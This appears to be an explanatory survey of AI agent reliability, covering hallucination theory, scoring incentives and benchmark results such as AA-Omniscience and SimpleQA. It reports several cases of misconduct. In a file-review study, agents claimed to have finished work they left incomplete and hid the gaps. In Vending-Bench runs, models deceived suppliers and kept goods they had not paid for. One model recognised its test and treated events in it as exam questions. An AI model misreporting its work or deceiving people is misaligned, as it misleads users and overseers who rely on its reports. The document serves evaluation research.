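| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 40% | 75% |
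| GPT-5.6 Luna | 22% | 75% | 96% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 18% | 74% | 90% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41% | 56% | 95% |

The strongest models in each family misled less often across all runs, largely because they finished more reviews. In the runs where models didn't finish, Smyth and colleagues found no clear evidence that more capable models were more honest.

Training may be why models report work they haven't done. A grader that sees only the final report can't distinguish finished work from a convincing claim, and may score the claim higher than a report that admits some work is unfinished. Or the training tasks may have been so easy that models always did what they reported, so they never had to learn the difference between doing the work and reporting it. The study did not test either explanation, but OpenAI has attributed o3's false claims about its own actions to graders that rewarded attempts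 that looked successful.

OpenAI tried to correct this by training on impossible tasks and rewarding models for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models came out after that change, yet 93.6% of their incomplete reviews were misleading. Smyth and colleagues also tried making agents delegate parts of the review to other agents. Five of the six models tested were then more likely to open every file, but between 83% and 100% of the incomplete reviews still hid that they were incomplete.

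These percentages don't apply to agents' work in general. The study has only five scenarios, and the researchers chose large, scattered collections of files because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour. The study does show that a user can't rely on an agent's report to know whether the work is finished, and needs a record of what the agent did.

### A simulated year in business

Vending-Bench, by Andon Labs, tests whether an agent can keep following one consistent goal and plan while running a simulated vending machine business. Each decision is simple, but a run can exceed 20 million tokens. In the original 2025 version, every model had runs that went off course. Agents misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or fell into loops.

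The current version of Vending-Bench gives an agent $500 and one simulated year to find suppliers, negotiate by email, order stock and set prices. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* lists added difficulties, including dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. The score is the year-end bank balance, averaged over several runs. The figures below come from Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* and its September update, *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

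| Model | Average final balance |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 |
| Grok 4.6 | $9,047 |

The leading models now make a profit over the whole year, but Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy would earn about $63,000, roughly four times as much as GPT-6 Astra earned. The newer Opus 5.5 made less than Opus 5, although the difference is within the published margin for Opus 5 of plus or minus $2,094.

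The balance also reflects deception, not just coherence. Andon Labs found that Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 all deceived suppliers. GPT-6 Sol, for example, kept goods it hadn't paid for.

Claude Fable 5.2 came only 12th, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). The model recognized the test and recalled details of the paper that describes it. It treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap and customer complaints as test questions, and it placed only small orders, so it missed the wholesale discounts. Its low rank may be due more to suspicion than to losing track of the business.

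## What counts as a hallucination and why models produce them

Language models sometimes make things up, both when working as agents on long tasks and when answering simple questions. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

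A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. Several other kinds of error can look the same to the user.

### One wrong answer, five explanations

Suppose someone asks how old a company's chief executive is. The model answers 52, but the right answer is 47.

| How the model arrived at 52 | What it is |
|---|---|
| Nothing in its training data or the prompt supported the number | Hallucination |
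| It recalled the right birth year but subtracted wrongly | Reasoning slip |
| Its training data ended before the company replaced its previous chief executive, who was 52 | Outdated belief |
| It worked out 47 in its written reasoning, then gave a higher number to make the executive seem more experienced | Deliberate falsehood |
| It said that it had no record of the age, but that a 1996 degree suggested about 52 | Guess marked as a guess |

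In the first four cases the user may see the same sentence, and a test that checks only the answer will count them all as the same error.

Researchers also define hallucination differently. Kalai and colleagues count any plausible falsehood, including some reasoning slips. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, it answered either 2 or 3 across ten trials. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out and correctly found one. *HalluLens* (2025), which introduces a hallucination benchmark, uses a narrower definition. It counts output as a hallucination if it is inconsistent with the training data or the prompt, and treats accuracy about the world as a separate question of factuality. An outdated claim that matches the training data is therefore a factual error but not a hallucination.

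### False about the world or unfaithful to a document

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the term to research on machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the source text. Researchers who worked on summaries then applied it to anything in a summary that the source document didn't support, even if it was true. The term later came to include false statements about the world in general.

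These two standards can conflict. Liu and colleagues imagine giving a model the sentence "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London" and asking where Holmes lives. If the model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address, its answer is true of the world but contradicts the supplied text. Conversely, a summary can be faithful to a news article but false because the article is mistaken.

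Liu and colleagues conclude that every test should state what counts as true, what the model could see and which source takes priority when sources conflict. The tester then splits the answer into claims and marks each one true, false or unknown. A single false claim makes the answer a hallucination. For example, if an article says that a company had revenue of $2.1 billion and missed forecasts, a summary that gives the correct revenue but says the company beat forecasts counts as a hallucination.

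*HAD* (2025) distinguishes falsehoods about the world that contradict established facts from those about invented things, such as a person who never existed. The second kind can be harder to catch because no reference work directly contradicts it.

### Three hard cases

A model's answer might contain a correct statement that water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain, but cite a journal article that doesn't exist. Liu and colleagues would count these as two claims and classify the answer as a hallucination because one is false. A test that grades only the statement about water would mark the answer correct.

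A lucky guess is harder to classify. If DeepSeek-V3 had guessed Kalai's birthday correctly, its answer would have passed a fact-check but would still have been an unsupported statement presented as fact. Nobody could tell from one answer that the model was guessing. Asking again can expose a guess, because the answer often changes.

A model might also express doubt when it gives a wrong answer, such as "I'm not sure, but maybe 3 July." *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) doesn't count this as a hallucination, because the doubt warns the reader to check. Liu and colleagues treat "X is likely true" as a different claim from "X is true", and would grade the hedged claim only if the model gave a probability that could be wrong, such as 70%.

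Many studies ignore this distinction. Kim and colleagues audited papers on hallucination from five major conferences and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors who answered a survey, 23 said that researchers should separate hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only four said they had done so in their own work.

### Why writing is harder than judging

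The best-known explanation of hallucination comes from a 2025 paper by Kalai and colleagues. *Nature* published a revised version in April 2026 (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*). They start with pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and assume that the training text contains no errors.

A finite set of plausible texts can be divided into valid texts (the set V) and texts that contain errors (the set E). In a hypothetical test, half the items are valid texts from the same source as the training data and half are errors picked at random from E. A language model can be used to classify these items because it assigns a probability to every text. A text is classified as valid if its probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of texts in E.

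Kalai and colleagues prove that a model generates errors at least about twice as often as it misjudges items on this test:

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the chance that a text the model generates contains an error, and err_iiv is the share of test items it misjudges ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"). δ is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the texts it accepts and their total probability in the training source. If δ and |V|/|E| are close to zero, a model that misjudges 10% of the items will produce errors at least 20% of the time.

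The factor of two follows from the two ways to misjudge an item. If the model accepts an error, it generates that error with a probability above 1/|E|, while the test presents it less than half as often, with a probability of 1/(2|E|). If the model rejects valid texts, it gives each of them a probability of at most 1/|E|. When δ is small, the total probability the model gives to all texts at or below this cut-off must be close to correct. The valid texts among them can account for a probability of at most |V|/|E|, so the rest of the total goes to errors.

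A model that answers "I don't know" to everything would never make an error, and neither would one that only recites its training documents. But neither predicts new text well, which is the aim of pretraining. Pretraining also tends to keep δ small, because if the model gave the accepted texts too much or too little total probability, rescaling that probability would improve its predictions.

### Facts that appear only once

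A model can learn spelling because it follows regular patterns, but it can't work out a person's birthday from their name. The share of such arbitrary facts that appear only once in the training data sets a minimum error rate for them.

The reasoning comes from a method that Alan Turing devised for estimating how much a sample has missed. If 20 of 100 birds that someone has observed belong to species seen only once, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20%. In the same way, many facts that appear once suggest that many others don't appear at all. Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) first applied this to language models. The 2025 version allows for questions and for "I don't know" answers in the training data. With at least 99% probability,

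err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where sr is the share of the N training examples whose question has an answer exactly once, and min|E_c| is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question. For birthdays that number is 364.

Kalai and colleagues expect that if 20% of birthday facts appear only once in the training data, a model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after pretraining. The correction terms lower this floor to about 19% with a billion training examples and about 8% with a million, if δ is zero.

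The floor isn't informative for facts that appear many times in the training data, such as capital cities, which models rarely get wrong. It doesn't explain invented citations either, because most books and articles appear in several places. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database. Miscounted letters also have a different cause, since models process text in tokens, not letters. Models can also repeat falsehoods from their training data.

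Simulations in Miao and Kearns' *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) support the main relationship. Hallucination rose roughly in a straight line with the share of facts that appeared only once in the training data. Giving extra weight to about 6% of the training examples made the models less calibrated and in some cases halved their hallucinations, which is consistent with the δ term.

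In science, though, known patterns make some unseen statements much more likely to be true than others. In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) drop the 2023 paper's assumption that facts are arbitrary and all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. They trained models to propose chemical formulas and changes to DNA sequences, and found that more once-seen facts in the training data led to more correct discoveries. By their theory, if half of the plausible candidates are true, a model can expect one discovery for each hallucination among them. Some of what the 2023 theory treats as error can therefore be useful.

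### When a guess pays

Companies train models further after pretraining, partly to reduce hallucination. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of scoring models undermines this effort. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, including SWE-bench, give no credit for "I don't know". Wrong answers lose no points on these tests, so any guess with some chance of being right is better than abstaining.

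Suppose instead that a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is a chosen threshold. A model that is right with probability c can expect

c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t) = (c − t)/(1 − t)

points from answering. This is positive only if c is greater than t. The table shows the expected score for three levels of confidence, assuming that the confidence matches the real chance of being right.

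| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | 20% confident | 60% confident | 95% confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary scoring) | 0 | +0.20 | +0.60 | +0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.60 | +0.20 | +0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −2.20 | −0.60 | +0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −7.00 | −3.00 | +0.50 |

Under ordinary scoring, a guess with a 20% chance of being right earns 0.2 points on average. At t = 0.5, a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses 1, so the same guess loses 0.6 points on average. Suppose a model can reliably answer 60 of the 100 questions on a test and has a 20% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. If it guesses on the other 40, it gets about 68 right and 32 wrong. Under ordinary scoring, it ranks above a model that answers only those 60 questions. At t = 0.5, it scores about 36, while the model that doesn't guess scores 60.

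The ranking of OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, also reverses when wrong answers are penalised. Kalai and colleagues found that o4-mini was right on 20.6% and wrong on 76.8%, while GPT-5-mini was right on 16.0%, wrong on 20.8% and abstained on the rest. Counting only correct answers puts o4-mini ahead. If each wrong answer loses a point, o4-mini scores −56 per 100 questions and GPT-5-mini scores −5, both below the 0 that a model would get by abstaining every time.

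Some school exams have long penalized wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues propose adding such penalties to existing benchmarks and stating the scoring rule in each question. Without a stated rule, the question doesn't indicate whether guessing or abstaining would score better when a model is unsure.

They tried this on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered every question twice and abstained if it judged the two answers inconsistent. When the questions didn't mention scoring, the check reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, from 71% to 61% for Gemini 3 Pro, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the questions stated a penalty of 1, the check raised every model's score, for example from 0.18 to 0.30 for GPT-5. Checking also helped when the stated penalty was zero, but that comparison is less informative because the models used a different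 check, which picked the better of the two answers.

The models mostly abstained more often as the stated threshold rose, but not often enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check.

### Does the argument apply to models in use?

The floor on errors applies to pretrained models, but people mostly use models that have had further training and can often search the web. A fact that appears once in the training data may be easy to look up, so the floor doesn't give a hallucination rate for a model with search. The argument about scoring still applies, because ordinary scoring rewards a guess when a search fails or a question has no available answer. Search also doesn't help with errors such as miscounted letters.

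The floor also doesn't make hallucination inevitable for a model that can abstain. Kalai and colleagues describe a program that answers questions using a database and a calculator, and responds "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates, but it isn't very useful. Santosh Vempala, who co-wrote the paper, says in a talk published by FAR.AI, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, that later training could in principle reduce hallucination to zero.

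This is compatible with the title of the 2023 paper, because "calibrated" has two meanings. In the theorem, a calibrated model generates each kind of text about as often as it occurs in the training source. More commonly, a model is called calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. A model that abstains whenever it is unsure is not calibrated in the first sense but can be perfectly calibrated in the second.

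Calibration in the second sense doesn't guarantee honest answers either. A model could get every question wrong, state 0% confidence each time and be perfectly calibrated. Whether to abstain is a separate decision, which depends on the model's confidence and how much harm a wrong answer would do.

### Can a model tell that it doesn't know?

In *Incentives or Ontology?*, Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) argue that changing incentives can't solve hallucination. In their view, language models only continue patterns in text, so they have no internal state of knowing or not knowing and can't withhold an answer. They say a model that answers "I don't know" is reproducing another learned pattern. They recommend an outside program that checks each claim against a structured database and blocks any that fail. This prevented all false answers in their experiments, but it needs a database that covers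 the question.

The SimpleQA results are strong evidence that models have a usable signal of which questions they are likely to get wrong. GPT-5-mini normally answered 37% of the questions and got 43% of those right. When the prompt told it to guess, it answered nearly all of them, and its overall accuracy rose from 16.0% to 21.8%. This implies that only about 9% of the extra answers were right. The model had therefore been abstaining on questions it was much less likely to get right, whatever it based those abstentions on.

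Naru News' *If AI doesn't know, why won't it just say "I don't know"?* (2026) describes a study of one possible mechanism inside models. Anthropic found a circuit, or group of connected components, that produces "I don't know" by default. A signal for familiar names switches it off. If a name is familiar but the model lacks the particular fact, the signal can still switch the circuit off, and the model makes up an answer. This would explain why a model can be more likely to make up an answer about someone fairly well known than about a complete stranger.

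Kim and colleagues reworded questions to look for signs of missing knowledge. If a model gives a wrong answer but answers correctly when the question is reworded, they call the error a semantic illusion. People make a similar mistake when they answer "two" to the question of how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, though they know it was Noah. If no rewording produces the right answer or an admission of doubt, the researchers call the error a confabulation. About ten rewordings were enough to give fairly stable labels.

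They then tested 14 existing methods for detecting or reducing hallucination on two models. The methods corrected semantic illusions far more often than confabulations. For confabulations, signals from inside the model were more informative than the wording or variation of its answers. But the detection methods were more likely to flag answers in which the model expressed uncertainty than either kind of hallucination, so such answers may account for some of the methods' apparent success.

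The labels are limited because the test counts a confident wrong answer as uncertainty, not hallucination, if the model expresses doubt under any other wording of the question and never answers correctly. The test also can't identify deliberate falsehoods, since a model that conceals an answer when asked one way may reveal it when asked another.

### Training models to abstain

A developer could use the threshold rule as a reward in training, so that a model scores higher by abstaining whenever its chance of being right is below t. Chris Hay, an engineer at IBM, says in the company's *The hidden incentives driving AI hallucinations* that reinforcement learning usually rewards only right answers, which teaches models not to abstain. His colleague Kate Soule warns of the opposite failure, in which a model says "I don't know" to everything. Vempala adds that reducing the penalty for "I don't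 know" during pretraining could have other undesirable effects.

GPT-5-mini abstained far more than the older o4-mini, so a company can change this behaviour from one model to the next. The comparison doesn't show how much rewards for abstention contributed, because the models also differ in other ways. Rewarding honesty in one setting may not make a model honest in another, as the GPT-5.6 models' misleading file reviews suggest.

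Companies train models on human ratings as well as benchmarks. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, so a model trained on these ratings can learn to sound sure even if every benchmark penalizes errors. Kalai and colleagues' experiment shows that a different scoring rule would favour a more cautious model, but it doesn't show that companies would choose that model over one that users prefer. Users also rarely say how sure they want a model to be before it answers, so the model would have to judge from the request whether a wrong answer would do more harm than no answer.

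## How often models hallucinate

The SimpleQA results that Kalai and colleagues reported give GPT-5-mini a hallucination rate of 21%, 25% or 57%, depending on what the number of wrong answers is divided by.

| Wrong answers as a share of | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 77% | 21% |
| Questions the model didn't get right | 97% | 25% |
| Questions the model attempted | 79% | 57% |

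The share of all questions answered wrongly shows how often wrong answers will turn up. The share of attempted questions answered wrongly shows how far to trust an answer the model gives. Dividing wrong answers by all the questions the model didn't get right, including those it declined to answer, measures how readily it guesses when it doesn't know. This last rate can be high even for a model that is rarely wrong. A model that answers 99 of 100 questions correctly and guesses wrongly on the other has a rate of 100%.

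Tests of long answers usually count individual claims instead. A rate per claim looks much lower than a rate per answer, because one answer can contain dozens of claims.

### How AA-Omniscience works

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reported that in November 2025 all but three of the models in a new test of factual recall were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one. The test has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). An AI agent writes the questions from authoritative sources, such as official documentation, and rewrites or discards any that are ambiguous or depend on the wording of one source. The researchers use frontier models' results to make sure that the final set is difficult enough.

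One question asks for the higher heating value of coke made from bituminous coal, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The right answer is 24.8. A reply of 25 is partially correct, 28.0 is wrong, and a reply that the model can't be certain without checking a source counts as an abstention. The models have no search or other tools. The prompt tells them that they should answer only if they are confident and that abstaining is better than being wrong. Another model grades the answers.

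A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1, and partial answers and abstentions earn 0. The index is the total as a percentage of the number of questions:

index = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

Here c is the number of correct answers, p of partially correct ones, i of incorrect ones and a of abstentions. This is the scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues propose, with a threshold of 50% confidence. The hallucination rate is

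i / (p + i + a)

so it leaves out every question that the model got right. To find the share of all questions that a model got wrong, one multiplies this rate by the share that it didn't get right.

Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is the new leading AI model* (2026) gives GPT-5.5 an accuracy of 57% and a hallucination rate of 86%. The hallucination rate covers only the 43% of questions the model failed to get right, so it gave wrong answers to 37% of all the questions. Subtracting 37 from 57 gives an index of 20, which matches the score in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* rankings from that spring.

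Claude Fable 5.1 got 67.2% of the questions right and had a hallucination rate of 72.6%, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). Out of every 1,000 questions, it got about 672 right, 238 wrong and 24 partly right, and it abstained on 66. The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions it didn't get fully right, or about 238 out of 328.

The next table gives the same calculations for six models on the original 6,000 questions. The last three columns are calculated from accuracy and the hallucination rate. "Wrong when answering" leaves out partial answers.

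| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong, all questions | Wrong when answering | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 16% | 26% | 22% | 58% | −6 |
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 39% | 81% | 49% | 56% | −10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 86% | 37% | 39% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 73% | 24% | 26% | 43 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 51% | 19% | 23% | 44 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 51% | 15% | 7% | 13% | 44 |

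GPT-5.5 had a higher hallucination rate than GPT-5 but gave fewer wrong answers, because it knew more. Haiku 4.5 had a much lower hallucination rate than GPT-5, meaning it guessed far less often when it didn't know the answer. Yet more than half of the answers it gave were wrong, about the same share as for GPT-5, so a user in 2025 with one answer from each of these two models would have had little reason to trust Haiku's more.

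A model that abstained on every question would get an index of 0, which would have put it fourth of the 36 models in the first tests. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this weakness but consider it rare in practice, since the most cautious of the 36 attempted 42% of the questions and the next attempted 65%. Abstaining improves a model's hallucination rate more easily than its index. In September 2026 the lowest hallucination rate in the rankings by Artificial Analysis was 1%, achieved by MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that must have abstained on nearly everything it didn't know.

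### From 4.8 to 44 in ten months

Claude Opus 4.1 led the first rankings on an AI reliability benchmark with an index of 4.8. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 13 within days, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. By September 2026 the best index was 44.

| Date | Best model | Index |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025, at launch | Claude Opus 4.1 | 4.8 |
| November 2025, later | Gemini 3 Pro | 13 |
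| April 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 33 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 40 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 44 |

The largest reduction in hallucination came from guessing less. Gemini 3.1 Pro's hallucination rate was 38 percentage points lower than Gemini 3 Pro's, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. With a rate of 50% and an index of 33, it must have answered about 55% of the questions correctly, almost the same as Gemini 3 Pro's 56%. The share of questions answered wrongly fell from nearly 40% to about 22%.

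Most later gains came from knowledge. Artificial Analysis (2026) attributes Fable 5's lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro mainly to higher accuracy. GPT-5.5 had gained 14 points on GPT-5.4, again largely because it knew more, with only a modest fall in its hallucination rate. Fable 5.1 then got more questions right than Fable 5 but guessed more, so that its rate rose from 63.6% to 72.6% and its index didn't improve. (Fable 5 scored 40 at its release, but the accuracy and rate that Artificial Analysis gave for it in September work out at 43.)

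Increasing what models know and getting them to guess less may require different methods. Among models whose sizes are public, larger ones tend to answer more questions correctly, but they don't reliably guess less. In 2025 Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, by then an old model, scored better on the index than larger versions of the Chinese model Kimi K2 because it declined to answer more often.

### What Gemini 4 Argon gives up

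Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra scored almost the same on the index, but Argon hallucinated much less and Astra answered more questions correctly. Tom's Hardware's *Google Gemini 4 Argon* reports a hallucination rate of 15% for Argon, the lowest of any model with a high overall Intelligence Index, and 51% for Astra. (Engadget gave 54% for Astra, the figure that Tom's Hardware gives for GPT-6.1 Sol.) Argon answered 51% of the questions correctly, compared with 63% for Astra.

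Per 100 questions, Astra gives about 12 more right answers than Argon and about 12 more wrong ones. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the two models are equally useful. If it does three times as much harm, so that each wrong answer cancels three right ones, Argon scores 29 and Astra 6. A lawyer looking for a precedent would probably prefer Argon, while someone who checks every answer anyway loses little by using Astra. Argon leaves about 42 questions in 100 without a full answer, and Astra would get some of those right.

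Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a newer version of the test, reports a rate of only 4% for Argon. Argon isn't among the top three models on that version's index, so its index score is at most 46. Given its 4% rate, it therefore answered at most about 48% of the questions correctly, compared with 68% for Fable 5.1. It answered about 2% of all the questions incorrectly, and gave no answer or a partial one to about half.

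### Version 1.1

The newer version, 1.1, came out in October 2026. It has 3,000 questions on the same 42 topics, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The firm removed saturated questions and the 600 it had published with the original test, added others, and corrected some that were ambiguous or wrong. Most models score lower on version 1.1 because of these changes, so a lower score doesn't mean a model got worse.

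The fall in Argon's hallucination rate from 15% to 4% isn't good evidence of improvement either. Removing questions that a model gets right lowers its accuracy but doesn't change its hallucination rate, which counts only the questions it doesn't get right. The fall must have another cause, which could be the new and corrected questions, a different grading model or a change in Argon itself.

Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest index on version 1.1, at 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 at 48 and Fable 5.1 at 46. Its hallucination rate is 11%, well above Argon's, although Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) calls Carbon the model least likely to hallucinate. Carbon leads on the index because it answers more questions correctly than Argon. Its published index and hallucination rate imply that it answered about 59% of the questions correctly and about 5% incorrectly.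 Fable 5.1 answered 68% correctly and 22% incorrectly, which gives a hallucination rate of about 69%.

When version 1.1 came out, there was little sign that companies had trained models on the public questions. Across 86 models, scores on the public and private questions differed by 0.2 points on average.

### Other short questions, and the rise in o3

OpenAI released SimpleQA in 2024. Its trainers wrote questions with one short answer that shouldn't change over time, and kept those on which a second person independently reached the same answer. At least one attempt by GPT-4 also had to be wrong. Besides accuracy, the test has an F-score, which combines accuracy on all questions with accuracy on attempted ones:

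F = 2c / (n + c + i)

where n is the number of questions, and c and i are the right and wrong answers. GPT-5-mini scores 23% and o4-mini 21%, so this measure slightly favours the more cautious model. It still rewards some guessing. A guess raises the F-score whenever its chance of being right is more than half the current score, so a model with an F-score of 50% gains from guesses that are only 26% likely to be right.

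SimpleQA has some wrong reference answers and many near-duplicate questions. In September 2025 researchers at Google released SimpleQA Verified, a corrected set of 1,000 questions with a better balance of topics. In November 2025 Google reported accuracy on this set of 72.1% for Gemini 3 Pro, 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34.9% for GPT-5.1 and 29.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Those figures don't show how often each model hallucinated, because accuracy doesn't distinguish wrong answers from abstentions. Sonnet 4.5 had one of the three lowest hallucination rates in the first AA-Omniscience results, published the same month.

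An earlier OpenAI test, PersonQA, drew much more attention in April 2025. It asks for facts about public figures. OpenAI's system card (a report on a model's tests and risks) for o3 and o4-mini gave these results:

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% |

OpenAI said the hallucination rate doubled from o1 to o3 because o3 makes more claims overall, both right and wrong, though many people took the doubling as a sign that reasoning models hallucinate more as they improve. OpenAI's explanation fits the numbers fairly well. If both columns are shares of all questions, o1 gave a right or wrong answer to 63% of them and o3 to 92%. The share of those answers that were wrong also rose, from 25% to 36%, but this is well short of doubling.

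The rise didn't continue with GPT-5. In its system card, published that August, OpenAI reported that the reasoning version made less than a fifth as many factual errors as o3 on three sets of questions that call for long answers. But in April 2026, GPT-5.5 still guessed readily when it couldn't look things up, with a hallucination rate of 86% on AA-Omniscience. GPT-6 Astra guesses much less, though still more than Argon.

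### Summaries, search and long answers

Vectara, a company that sells search and AI tools to businesses, tests models by asking them to summarize a document using only the information in it. A detector then checks each summary for anything the document doesn't support. The hallucination rate is the share of summaries with unsupported content, excluding cases where the model declined to write one.

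By October 2025 this test was close to saturated. The Day After AI's *Gemini 2.0 Flash Hits 0.7% Hallucination Rate* ranks Gemini 2.0 Flash second at 0.7%, behind a specialized model from the Chinese company Ant Group at 0.6%. At such low rates, a detector that misjudged even 1 summary in 100 could change the order of the leading models.

The following month, Vectara replaced the test with one that used more than 7,700 longer articles from fields such as law, medicine and finance, and hallucination rates were much higher. Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 13.6%, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 were also above 10%. These models were far stronger than Gemini 2.0 Flash at most other tasks, so the change reflects the difficulty of the documents more than progress in the models.

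With search, a model can look up a fact that it never learned. The FACTS suite, which Google DeepMind published with the data science platform Kaggle in December 2025, tests this separately from recall, from answers based on a supplied document and from questions about images. All models use the same search tool, and many of the search questions need several facts from different pages. The best overall score was 68.8%, for Gemini 3 Pro. On the search part these were the results:

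| Model | Right answers with search |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.8% |
| GPT-5 | 77.7% |
| Grok 4 | 75.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.9% |

Even the best model failed on about one question in six. Some of those failures were abstentions, so its hallucination rate was lower. Google made both the suite and the top-scoring model, but the suite includes private questions, which limits how far any company could train for it.

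Long answers need to be checked claim by claim, because a biography can be mostly right and still contain a false date. FActScore, from 2023, splits model-written biographies into individual facts and checks each against Wikipedia. LongFact, from Google DeepMind, is a set of prompts that call for long answers about concepts or particular objects. A model then checks each claim in those answers using web searches.

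OpenAI ran seven of its models on these questions without browsing. Its chart *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* shows rates of 0.8% to 5.9% for LongFact's questions on concepts, 1.1% to 9.6% for its questions on objects, and 3.7% to 37.7% for FActScore. Each model's FActScore rate was between 3 and 16 times its rate on concepts. Kalai and colleagues would expect more errors on the details of a minor figure's life, which may appear only once or twice in the training data, than on a well-known concept that many people have written about.

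### Why a model can lead one test and trail on another

Gemini 3 Pro came first on SimpleQA Verified and FACTS, and led the AA-Omniscience index in November 2025. But it invented details in about one in seven summaries on Vectara's harder test, and its hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience was 88%. It answered enough questions correctly to lead tests that mainly reward right answers, but it rarely declined to answer.

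Summarizing a document doesn't require outside knowledge, which is why a small, specialized model could lead Vectara's older test. Outside knowledge may even hurt a model's score, because Vectara's detector should count a true fact missing from the document as a hallucination. Vectara suggested that reasoning models do worse because they draw inferences instead of staying close to the text, but the leaderboard alone can't show whether that is the cause.

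A model that uses search also has to choose a good query, recognize a reliable page and read it correctly. Background knowledge still helps with the query. Artificial Analysis gives the example of a programmer's question about "MCP", which a model should recognize as the Model Context Protocol, a way to connect models to tools. A model that searches for "Multi Client Persistence" instead will get irrelevant pages.

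The best model also varies by subject. In the first AA-Omniscience results, Claude Opus 4.1 did best in law, software engineering and the humanities, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and science. An overall ranking is therefore a poor guide for a hospital or law firm, which would do better to test models on questions from its own work.

### News answers and real conversations

Test questions are usually harder than the ones people ask, and most of these tests exclude the search tools that people use. Studies of ordinary use avoid both problems, but a person or a model has to check the answers.

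The largest study of AI answers to news questions is *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, which the European Broadcasting Union (an association of public broadcasters) and the BBC published in October 2025. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, put news questions to ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They judged more than 3,000 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context and the separation of fact from opinion, and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them.

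Only some of these problems were hallucinations. The most common were serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading references, which appeared in 31% of answers. Major accuracy problems, including invented details and outdated information, appeared in 20%. Some answers named Pope Francis as the current pope after his death. If that error came from old training data, the information was outdated rather than invented. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, more than twice the rate of any other assistant, mostly because of poor sourcing.

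The study covers the free versions available in mid-2025, so its percentages don't describe the assistants of late 2026. It also doesn't show how the underlying models would rank without search. Gemini's result largely reflected how the product handled its references, which a company can change without training a new model.

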